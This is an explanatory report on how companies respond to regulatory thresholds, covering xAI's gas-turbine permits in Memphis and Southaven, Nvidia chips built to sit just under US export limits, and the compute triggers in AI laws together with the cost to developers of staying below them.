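A gas turbine that supplies a data centre's everyday power cannot meet an emissions limit by running for only 43 hours a year. xAI, the developer of the Grok models and now part of SpaceX, began installing turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in June 2024 without an air permit. The local regulator, the Shelby County Health Department, initially took the view that xAI's temporary turbines did not need permits (The Daily Memphian, *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*, 2024).

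The Southern Environmental Law Center and three other groups challenged this in their *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024). They counted nearly 20 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 megawatts, and argued that at least the four largest, of 16 megawatts each, needed a permit before installation even if they were temporary. Opponents later estimated that the site had 35 turbines at its peak, with the potential to emit 1,000 to 2,100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

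On 2 July 2025 the department issued a construction permit to an xAI affiliate for 15 turbines. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an anonymous brief that quotes from the permit and the later appeal, gives the turbines' potential emissions as 87.14 tons of nitrogen oxides a year and describes the permit as a new minor source permit. That total is below both the 100-ton and 250-ton thresholds. The turbines were to have selective catalytic reduction, and the department said xAI had met all applicable rules, according to the Tri-State Defender.

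The affiliate has since asked for an operating permit covering 12 turbines instead of 15, according to the Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice*. If the turbines are all alike, the change would reduce their potential emissions to about 70 tons.

On the day it issued the permit, the department released a decision that temporary turbines of any size needed no permit because they were "nonroad engines", a category that includes portable generators and construction machinery. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and Young, Gifted & Green, a local environmental group, appealed against the permit and the decision. They pointed out that the Clean Air Act does not count an engine as nonroad if it is subject to federal standards for new stationary sources. Those standards cover turbines that burn more than 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, and the smallest turbines on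 the site burned about 60 million.

They also argued that Colossus was already a major source when the department issued the permit. At least 11 turbines that the permit did not cover were still on site, and these alone could emit at least 560 tons a year. If Colossus was already a major source, the 87 tons that the permit added should have required major source review.

In December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted 6–1 to dismiss the appeal as moot, accepting xAI's statement that it had removed the unpermitted turbines. The board did not decide whether the turbines had needed permits.

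### A power plant on trailers in Southaven

In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that turbines at a site in Southaven, just across the state line, would not need permits. The exemption required the turbines to be both mobile and temporary. The regulator considered them mobile because they were on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. If the turbines fell outside the permit programme, xAI did not have to keep the plant's emissions below 250 tons.

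The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, alleging that the companies had installed 27 turbines between August and December 2025 without an air permit (NAACP, 2026). Earthjustice, one of the two legal groups representing the plaintiffs, states in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold. They could also emit 19 tons of formaldehyde, nearly twice the threshold for a single hazardous pollutant.

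The plaintiffs want the court to stop xAI running unpermitted turbines, require the best available controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May they asked for an immediate injunction. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (2026) reports their argument that there was "nothing 'mobile' about" the plant because each turbine was more than 100 feet long and weighed 200,000 pounds.

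xAI replied that Mississippi's regulator had approved the turbines and that the state's rules allowed them. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that citizen suits of this kind were unconstitutional. In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed, with support from Mississippi's governor and a Pentagon official, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). By then the site had 57 turbines.

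Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) report in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* that EPA's administrator backed the request in July. However, EPA's own rule on turbines, published on 15 January 2026, supports the plaintiffs on the central question. In a passage that the NAACP quotes, the agency wrote that it had historically regulated combustion turbines, even portable ones, "as stationary sources". In *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig also considers the rule contrary to the government's position.

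xAI has meanwhile obtained a major source permit for a permanent plant. In March 2026 Mississippi's permit board voted unanimously to approve 41 turbines, which Webull describes as a 1.2-gigawatt plant. A state official said the permit "goes above and beyond what is required by law", according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. In April the NAACP and two other groups appealed against the permit.

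The permitted emissions in Memphis help explain why xAI did not seek a minor permit in Southaven. If those 15 Memphis turbines have a capacity of 16 megawatts each, their 87.14 tons come to about 0.36 tons per megawatt. The unpermitted turbines in Southaven, which the complaint puts at 495 megawatts, emit about 3.4 tons per megawatt, more than nine times as much. At the Memphis rate, a plant would reach 250 tons at about 690 megawatts. A 1.2-gigawatt plant would emit about 435 tons, so it would be a major source even with similar controls. Its owner would have to build a much smaller plant or cut emissions much further to stay minor.

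The temporary turbines' exemption depended on a 12-month limit, but on 30 July the state agreed to let 13 of them run past it, three by up to five months, according to Our Tupelo's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. xAI must remove all the temporary turbines by July 2027. The court postponed the injunction hearing it had set for 24 August.

On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown allowed the federal government to join the case but refused to let it end the suit on its own authority, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has that power.

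On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that she accepted that Mississippi's regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view, but held that this did not bind the court. She wrote that the turbines are not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. The ruling removes xAI's main argument for needing no permit and lets the case proceed, but the court has not yet decided whether the company violated the Clean Air Act.

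## AI chips designed to fit under US export limits

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI data-centre chips to China. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, has designed several products to fall just below the licensing threshold.

The original rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), covered only chips that both exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score was the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations. BIS would refuse most licence applications by default, so for China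 the licence requirement was close to a ban.

Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them waiting for each other.

### A slower link

Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, the speed at which the US export limit applied. For China the company made the A800, a version of the chip with its links cut to 400. Euronews (2022) quoted Nvidia's statement that the A800 passed the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. Reprogramming mattered because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600.

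The A800 went into production in the third quarter of 2022, about as soon as the rule appeared. The government had already told Nvidia in August that chips roughly matching the A100 in both processing power and link speed would need a licence. According to Fortune (2023), the company estimated that $400 million in quarterly sales was at stake.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip could avoid it by staying below either threshold. Nvidia's newer H100 scored more than three times the processing limit of 4,800, and getting under it would have meant cutting the chip's processing power by more than two-thirds. Nvidia instead slowed the chip's links to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800. The H800 kept the H100's processing power, which the rule was meant to keep out of China. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later trained its V3 model, one of the strongest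 open models of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

### What BIS measured instead

In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed from the test, as National Law Review notes. One passage in the introduction to the new rule says the bureau kept it, but the legal definition of a restricted chip no longer mentions it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) kept the figure of 4,800 but defined the score more carefully, under the name total processing performance (TPP):

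TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bits in each input.

The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. The 2022 wording used the bit length of the widest input or output, but chips often multiply 16-bit numbers and store the total in 32 bits, so a literal reading could give the A100 a score of either 4,992 or 9,984. The 2023 formula uses only the bit length of the inputs to the multiplication, which gives 4,992.

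BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones that together did the same work. If a designer split a chip like the A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, into three equal parts, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be about 6.0. The new rule restricts any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all three would remain restricted.

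For chips that makers design or market for data centres, the rule has two levels.

| TPP | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

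Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, face no restriction below 4,800, whatever their density. At 4,800 or above, their sellers can use the notice procedure.

The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, and Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders before then. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had applied the rule immediately to its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips, Fortune (2023) reported in November. BIS had already objected to long notice periods, saying that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

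### The RTX 4090D and the H20

Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, was over the new limit. It can perform about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 5,285. In late December 2023, about ten weeks after BIS announced the rule, Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090D for China. Its specifications list 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384, with the same top clock speed. The calculation is

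- 660.6 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 = 588.3 trillion operations a second, or 294.2 trillion multiply-and-add steps;
- 2 × 294.2 × 8 bits = a TPP of about 4,707.

The modified card's score is 2% below the limit. The cores come in blocks of 128, and the original card has 128 blocks. Nvidia could have kept 116 blocks and scored about 4,790, which is still under the limit, but it kept 114. A factory owner might leave a similar margin by asking for a permit limit of 95 tons when the threshold is 100.

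The 4090D's chip measures about 609 square millimetres, so its performance density is 7.7, well over the 5.92 threshold. If Nvidia had marketed the same chip for data centres, the company would have needed an export licence. The card's legal status therefore depends on its intended market as well as its speed, although a buyer could install it in a server.

The H20, a data-centre chip that Nvidia also designed for China after the 2023 rule, had no such exemption. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368.

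| Chip | TPP | Density | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3,350 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 1,008 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 |

The limit that mattered for the H20 was 2,400, where the notice requirement begins, and the chip is only 1.3% below it. Its density is also under 3.2, so Nvidia did not have to notify BIS. A researcher who looked only for chips just below 4,800 would miss the H20, which is at less than half that level.

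The H20 has 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, because BIS had set no limit on memory. It is therefore much better at running a finished model than at training one. To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read much of the model from memory but does comparatively little arithmetic with it, while training needs far more arithmetic for each reading.

### Workaround or compliance

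BIS's density measure would prevent what the agency called a "technical workaround". In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit so that China could use it for AI, she would restrict the new chip the next day.

Nvidia held that a chip below a published limit complies with the law. It called the 2022 limit a "clear test" but declined to tell reporters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800. It said it had designed the 4090D to comply fully with the controls and had discussed the card extensively with the government during development.

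Nvidia really did slow the A800's links, and anyone could check the figure, whereas the government accused Louisiana-Pacific of understating its emissions. But BIS had used link speed as a proxy for how useful a chip was for training AI, and a chip could fall below the limit while losing little of that usefulness. By 2023 the bureau had concluded that chips not covered by its first rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

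### The rules in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, in a letter instead of a published rule, that it now needed a licence to export the H20 and any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. This brought back link speed, which BIS had dropped as a criterion 18 months earlier, and also covered memory speed, which had made the H20 attractive. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the Trump administration reversed course three months after the letter and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

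On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, whose TPP is the same as the H100's and nearly seven times the H20's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, put this into effect. The H200 still needs a licence because the 4,800 threshold did not change, but BIS now considers applications case by case if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

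The rule names AMD's MI325X as another chip that qualifies. By AMD's specifications, its TPP is about 20,919, less than half a percent under the limit. AMD launched the chip more than a year before the limit existed, so BIS must have fitted the limit to the chip, and the small gap is not evidence of bunching. BIS may also have fitted the original limit of 600 gigabytes a second to the A100, which had exactly that link speed. Regulators who know the products on sale will often set a limit very close to one of them, so the best way to tell whether the company or the regulator adjusted is to check whether the product or the limit came first.

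The conditions attached to the new policy make it much harder to design a chip for the limit:

- The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.
- Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half of the processing power that its maker has shipped to US customers in the same product. A special version for China, like the A800, would have no US sales, so its quota would be zero.
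- The exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch.
- An independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Under the earlier rules, BIS relied on the highest figure in the manufacturer's own manual or brochure.

The policy covers only exports from the United States, and most of these chips are made in Asia. They would therefore enter the United States for testing and presumably incur a 25% import tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

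A January 2025 rule for chip factories added transistor count to the quantities that companies must watch. Companies can use the count as one way to show that a chip is not restricted. The law firm ArentFox Schiff gives limits of 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, provided the package contains no high-bandwidth memory. Raising the limit on a schedule keeps it useful for longer as ordinary chips improve.

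The government has also focused on who buys the chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and it had issued no replacement by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Companies with headquarters in China still needed a licence anywhere outside the United States, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). But instead of buying chips, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

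BIS acknowledged this gap in October 2023. Its response, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules* (2026), was a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for chips going to overseas data centres that serve companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences because buyers might divert the chips elsewhere. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to obtain them. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 but three to close the rental gap, perhaps because a data centre's customers are harder to identify than a chip's published link speed.

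### A ban and a duty to report

Nvidia responded quickly because the notch was very large. It stood to lose $400 million in sales a quarter, and it could keep those sales by slowing a chip's link or disabling a few cores. It could also sell the weaker chip in China and the full version everywhere else, so the redesign cost it nothing in other markets. These chips are good evidence that a technology company will design a product around a published threshold when the alternative is losing a large market. But they all come from one company, and there are too few for a statistical test.

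These chips are much weaker evidence about laws under which crossing a threshold mainly requires paperwork, as with toxic chemical reports and many of the compute triggers for AI models. A developer that must file a report can still sell its product. A company would have little reason to disable a ninth of a chip to avoid filing a report unless filing led to something worse.

The RTX 4090 is an intermediate case. As a gaming card with a total processing performance above 4,800, it was eligible for the notice procedure, so Nvidia could have notified BIS of its Chinese orders and waited 25 days. It made the 4090D instead. BIS could have refused after the 25 days, and neither Nvidia nor its Chinese distributors could plan a product around uncertain permission.

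## The AI compute triggers and the models near them

The US export limits depend mainly on a chip's speed, while laws on AI models depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About a thousand A100s would therefore need a year to reach 10^25, the main compute threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

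For an ordinary language model, two numbers are enough for a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs one multiply-and-add step per parameter, which counts as two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

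The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP).

Another model on the Commission's list has 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, so its total is higher, at 1.3 × 10^23. Developers can also calculate the total from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission counts every operation equally, whereas the export score gives more weight to operations on longer numbers.

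### The legal lines

The US federal government was the first to set a compute trigger. Executive Order 14110, issued by President Biden in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, as *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes.

California, New York and Illinois have since adopted the same figure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations".

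| Rule | Line | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | "greater than 10^23 FLOP", for models that generate language, images or video | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | In use since 2025, not binding |
| EU AI Act | "greater than 10^25" | Notice to the Commission, model tests, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
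| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 | Notice to the government, security for the model, sharing of safety test results | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | "greater than 10^26" | Public report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | "greater than 10^26" | Public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
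| Illinois SB 315 | "greater than 10^26" | Public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Each state law also has a revenue threshold. A developer above the 10^26 compute threshold is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois will require the framework and a yearly independent audit from 2028. A smaller developer's public report needs only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

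Earlier versions set different thresholds. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered models above 10^26 only if the training cost more than $100 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It set a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. New York's original 2025 law defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute, according to JD Supra. The law also covered some smaller models trained on a larger model's output, a method called distillation. The amended version that the governor signed in March 2026 uses the revenue threshold instead.

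A later federal executive order did not replace the revoked figure. It set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but left the director of the National Security Agency to set the amount of compute, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

The EU figures are less rigid than those in the state laws. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can try to persuade the Commission that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The 10^23 figure is only a guide, so a model that can do nothing but transcribe speech is outside the rules even if its developer used 10^24 operations to train it.

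### Planned training and later training

A developer can be subject to some of these rules before it has performed the operations.

| Rule | Does planned training count? | Does the developer add later training? |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 10^23 | No, duties begin when the model goes on the market | Yes |
| EU AI Act, 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Yes | Not specified |
| California and New York | Yes, once training has begun | Yes |
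| Illinois | Probably, once training has begun | Yes |

Under the AI Act, a developer must estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use. California and New York cover a developer that has started training and "intends to use" enough compute to exceed the threshold. Illinois instead refers to anyone who "initiates the training of" a frontier model, which probably has the same effect.

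Computation outside the main training run can take a model over the EU line of 10^25 operations. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 operations in the main run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private training text with another model, and 10^24 on reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding success at practice tasks. The main run is 20% below the line, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The developer must count the operations used to generate all the text, even if it kept only a tenth of it.

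The European Commission does not count safety tests, failed experiments or the training of a larger model that the developer uses for distillation. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the finished model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler argued against counting the compute used in training after the main run. This later training usually added about 1% and, in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model, about 14%. An addition of 14% changes the legal status only of a model already close to the threshold, but a test for bunching depends on those models.

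### How many models are above each line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. The counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the main public database of AI models. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025.

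Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP in three scenarios. The scenarios differ in how much developers invest, how many notable models they release and how many of those use nearly as much compute as the largest.

| Scenario | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
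| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning expect 45 to 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above 10^25. Both forecasts exclude many lesser-known models. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a main training run.

The median scenario had about ten models above 10^26 by the start of 2026. In July of that year the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that "only a handful" had passed that threshold, which would put the count closer to the conservative scenario. This is weak evidence because the firm gave no list. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) offers some support, since it finds that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than in 2024, whereas the median scenario assumed growth of 18% a year. But databases are slow to add new models, and developers disclose less than they used to, so the true number above 10^26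 may be well above a handful.

About 30 models were already within a factor of ten of the 10^26 threshold in April 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* overstates the gap by putting the threshold several orders of magnitude, meaning at least a hundredfold, above current models.

Developers can now reach these thresholds quickly. A developer running 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at half their top speed would pass 10^25 operations in a little over two days and 10^26 in about 23. Unless lawmakers raise the thresholds, many models that are far from the most advanced will exceed them. The Commission can adjust the EU threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model.

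### What the distribution should look like

Nobody appears to have published a test for bunching at any of these thresholds. Kumar and Manning mention that the rules could discourage companies from releasing models above the thresholds, but they do not look for a cluster of models below them.

Their data still suggest what a distribution without bunching would look like. From 2017 to 2023, models of a given size used roughly ten times as much compute in total as models a tenth of that size. They estimate that in 2023, models between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 operations used a total of 1.22 × 10^26, and models in the tenfold range below used 1.16 × 10^25. Models in the upper range also used about ten times as much each, so the two ranges must have contained similar numbers of models. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, the distribution is therefore roughly flat up to the largest models.

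On a logarithmic scale, the gap between 9.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 covers about 2% of a tenfold range. Kumar and Manning expect developers to release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. If each tenfold range contains about that many, about one model every three years should fall in the 5% below a threshold.

Such a low expected number would make even a small cluster noticeable. If five developers stopped at 95% of the threshold in the same year, chance would be a very poor explanation. A researcher could detect this without the thousands of observations used for factories or hog farms, but would need to know each model's compute to within a few per cent.

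The database also covers some models better than others. Both forecasts use only the models that Epoch AI classes as notable, which in May 2025 were 156 of at least 324 models above 10^23. Epoch AI also searches specifically for models above 10^25, so it may miss more models just below that level than above it. That would make the cluster look smaller than it is, or hide it.

### Why a run 5% below the line would not show

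For many models, the figure in the database is an outsider's estimate. Stanford HAI reports that developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and training data size, the two numbers in the formula. Even for 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models.

When a developer discloses little, Epoch AI looks for models whose scores on standard tests match those of the weakest models known to be above 10^25 FLOP. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but test scores also improve when developers find better training methods. If a developer stopped at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and trained its model well, the model could be wrongly listed as above the threshold.

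Someone who knows a model's total parameter count, but not how many parameters it uses for each token, can get the wrong estimate from the formula. DeepSeek's technical report for its V3 model gives 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Multiplying those together and then by 6 gives 6 × 10^25, six times the EU line. But V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, which brings the estimate down to 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the line.

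Even much smaller errors would conceal a cluster. If outside estimates were typically wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and ten developers each stopped at 9.5 × 10^24, about five would appear to be above 10^25 and the others would be scattered below it. Poleg warns in *Frontier training compute* that estimates for recent and undisclosed models can also change after publication.

Outsiders also do not always measure the quantity that the law uses. The database's field list, reproduced by DataHub, has a separate entry for compute used after the main run, which the EU and state laws add to the total. A researcher who counted only the main run would put the model in the earlier example at 8 × 10^24, but its legal total is 1.05 × 10^25.

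Developers know their own totals much better, but the Commission still accepts estimates that are accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30%. A developer that had used 1.2 × 10^25 could therefore report 9.5 × 10^24 in good faith.

The Commission's AI Office is best placed to test for bunching. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computing resources they used, and the office can ask to see it. These duties start at around 10^23, so the records should cover models on both sides of 10^25. But many open-source models are exempt from this documentation unless they pose systemic risk, so the records could include open models just above 10^25 and miss those just below it.

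### Models that stay below for other reasons

Even exact compute figures would not show why a developer stopped where it did. Epoch AI's researchers concluded in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier that year. By their account, OpenAI was getting better returns from reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from a larger main training run, and it had too little time before the release to scale up the reinforcement learning. That explanation has nothing to do with regulation, though the drop in compute could look like an attempt to avoid a threshold.

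Limited hardware can also keep a model below a compute threshold. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's slowed H800 chips and stayed well below the EU threshold, but a shortage of advanced chips is at least as plausible a reason as the AI Act.

Many developers near the lowest threshold simply have small budgets. The Commission's first draft suggested 10^22 operations as the mark of a general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines raised this to 10^23 because the examples below that figure were research models from universities and non-profit groups. Of the eight models the Commission lists to support the new figure, seven are at or above it. This pattern reflects how the Commission chose the examples and the threshold, just as the US government chose an export limit slightly above AMD's existing chip.

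The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any known model had used in training. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of that year, used about half that amount. Models released while the order was in force were below the threshold because developers had not yet reached that scale. Grok-3 was released about a month after the order ended, so xAI had probably done most of the training while the reporting requirement still applied.

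## Whether a developer would hold a training run under the trigger

A developer planning a run slightly above a compute trigger can train a smaller model instead, much as the owner of a plant that would emit 105 tons can keep emissions under 100. The choice depends on how burdensome the duties above the trigger are and how much the developer would lose by training a smaller model. Outsiders can roughly estimate that loss, which indicates how burdensome the duties would have to be for a developer to stay under the trigger.

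### What crossing adds

Most duties in the state laws apply to the company as a whole, so nearly all the compliance cost comes with the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer has to write a safety framework, set up incident reporting and, in Illinois, pay for audits. Its second model above the threshold requires little more than a public report and a summary of the risk assessment. A company that already has one such model therefore gains almost nothing by keeping the next one below the threshold.

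A growing company that keeps its first large model under the trigger mostly postpones the cost of compliance. If its next model will be several times larger, the company saves perhaps a year of audits and reports but still has to set up a compliance process. The leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks and testing their models before these laws required it, so the laws added less to their costs.

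California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and the European Commission can fine one up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Both fines are for breaking the rules, so a developer that expects to comply has little reason to count them as a cost of crossing the trigger. The cost of legal exposure is harder to predict, because regulators and plaintiffs can hold a company to the framework it publishes.

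Training a smaller model does not remove that exposure. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could treat a large amount of training compute as a sign that harm was foreseeable, even where no formal threshold applies. A court that reasoned this way would treat a model trained with just under 10^26 operations almost the same as one trained with just over that number.

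### Two runs cut to 9.9 × 10^25

Suppose one developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and another plans 10^27, and both cut their runs to 9.9 × 10^25. One way to measure the sacrifice is in time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If r is the planned compute divided by the reduced compute, the cut gives up

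ln(r) ÷ ln(5) years of growth.

For the first developer, r is 1.21 and the cut equals about six weeks of growth. For the second, r is 10.1 and the cut equals just over 17 months. Epoch AI puts the growth rate at four to six times a year, which would make the second figure 15.5 to 20 months.

Growth in training compute could also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of that growth to longer training runs, and runs are unlikely to get much longer than a year. If their length had stayed fixed, compute would have grown by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, the two cuts would equal almost nine weeks and two years of growth, respectively.

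The sacrifice can also be measured in money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the cost of a run as

operations ÷ (chip's top speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price of a chip for an hour.

An Nvidia H800 has a top speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If developers reach 25% of that speed and pay $2 an hour per chip, both within the ranges that Denain and Wu use, 10^26 operations cost about $225 million.

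Cutting a training run reduces the model's commercial value, but the developer keeps the money it doesn't spend. Suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to that value, and that each developer plans its run so that the last dollar of compute is only just worth spending. If the planned run costs K, cutting its compute to 1/r of the plan loses K × ln(r) in value and saves K × (1 − 1/r) in compute costs.

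| | Planned 1.2 × 10^26 | Planned 10^27 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the planned run | $270 million | $2.25 billion |
| Value lost by the cut | $52 million | $5.2 billion |
| Compute saved | $47 million | $2.0 billion |
| Net loss | $5 million | $3.2 billion |

The second cut removes about 43 times as many operations as the first, but the net loss is nearly 700 times as large. A developer, like the plant owner who gives up tons of emissions, first removes the operations that matter least. Across Denain and Wu's ranges for price and efficiency, the first developer would lose between $2.5 million and $12 million.

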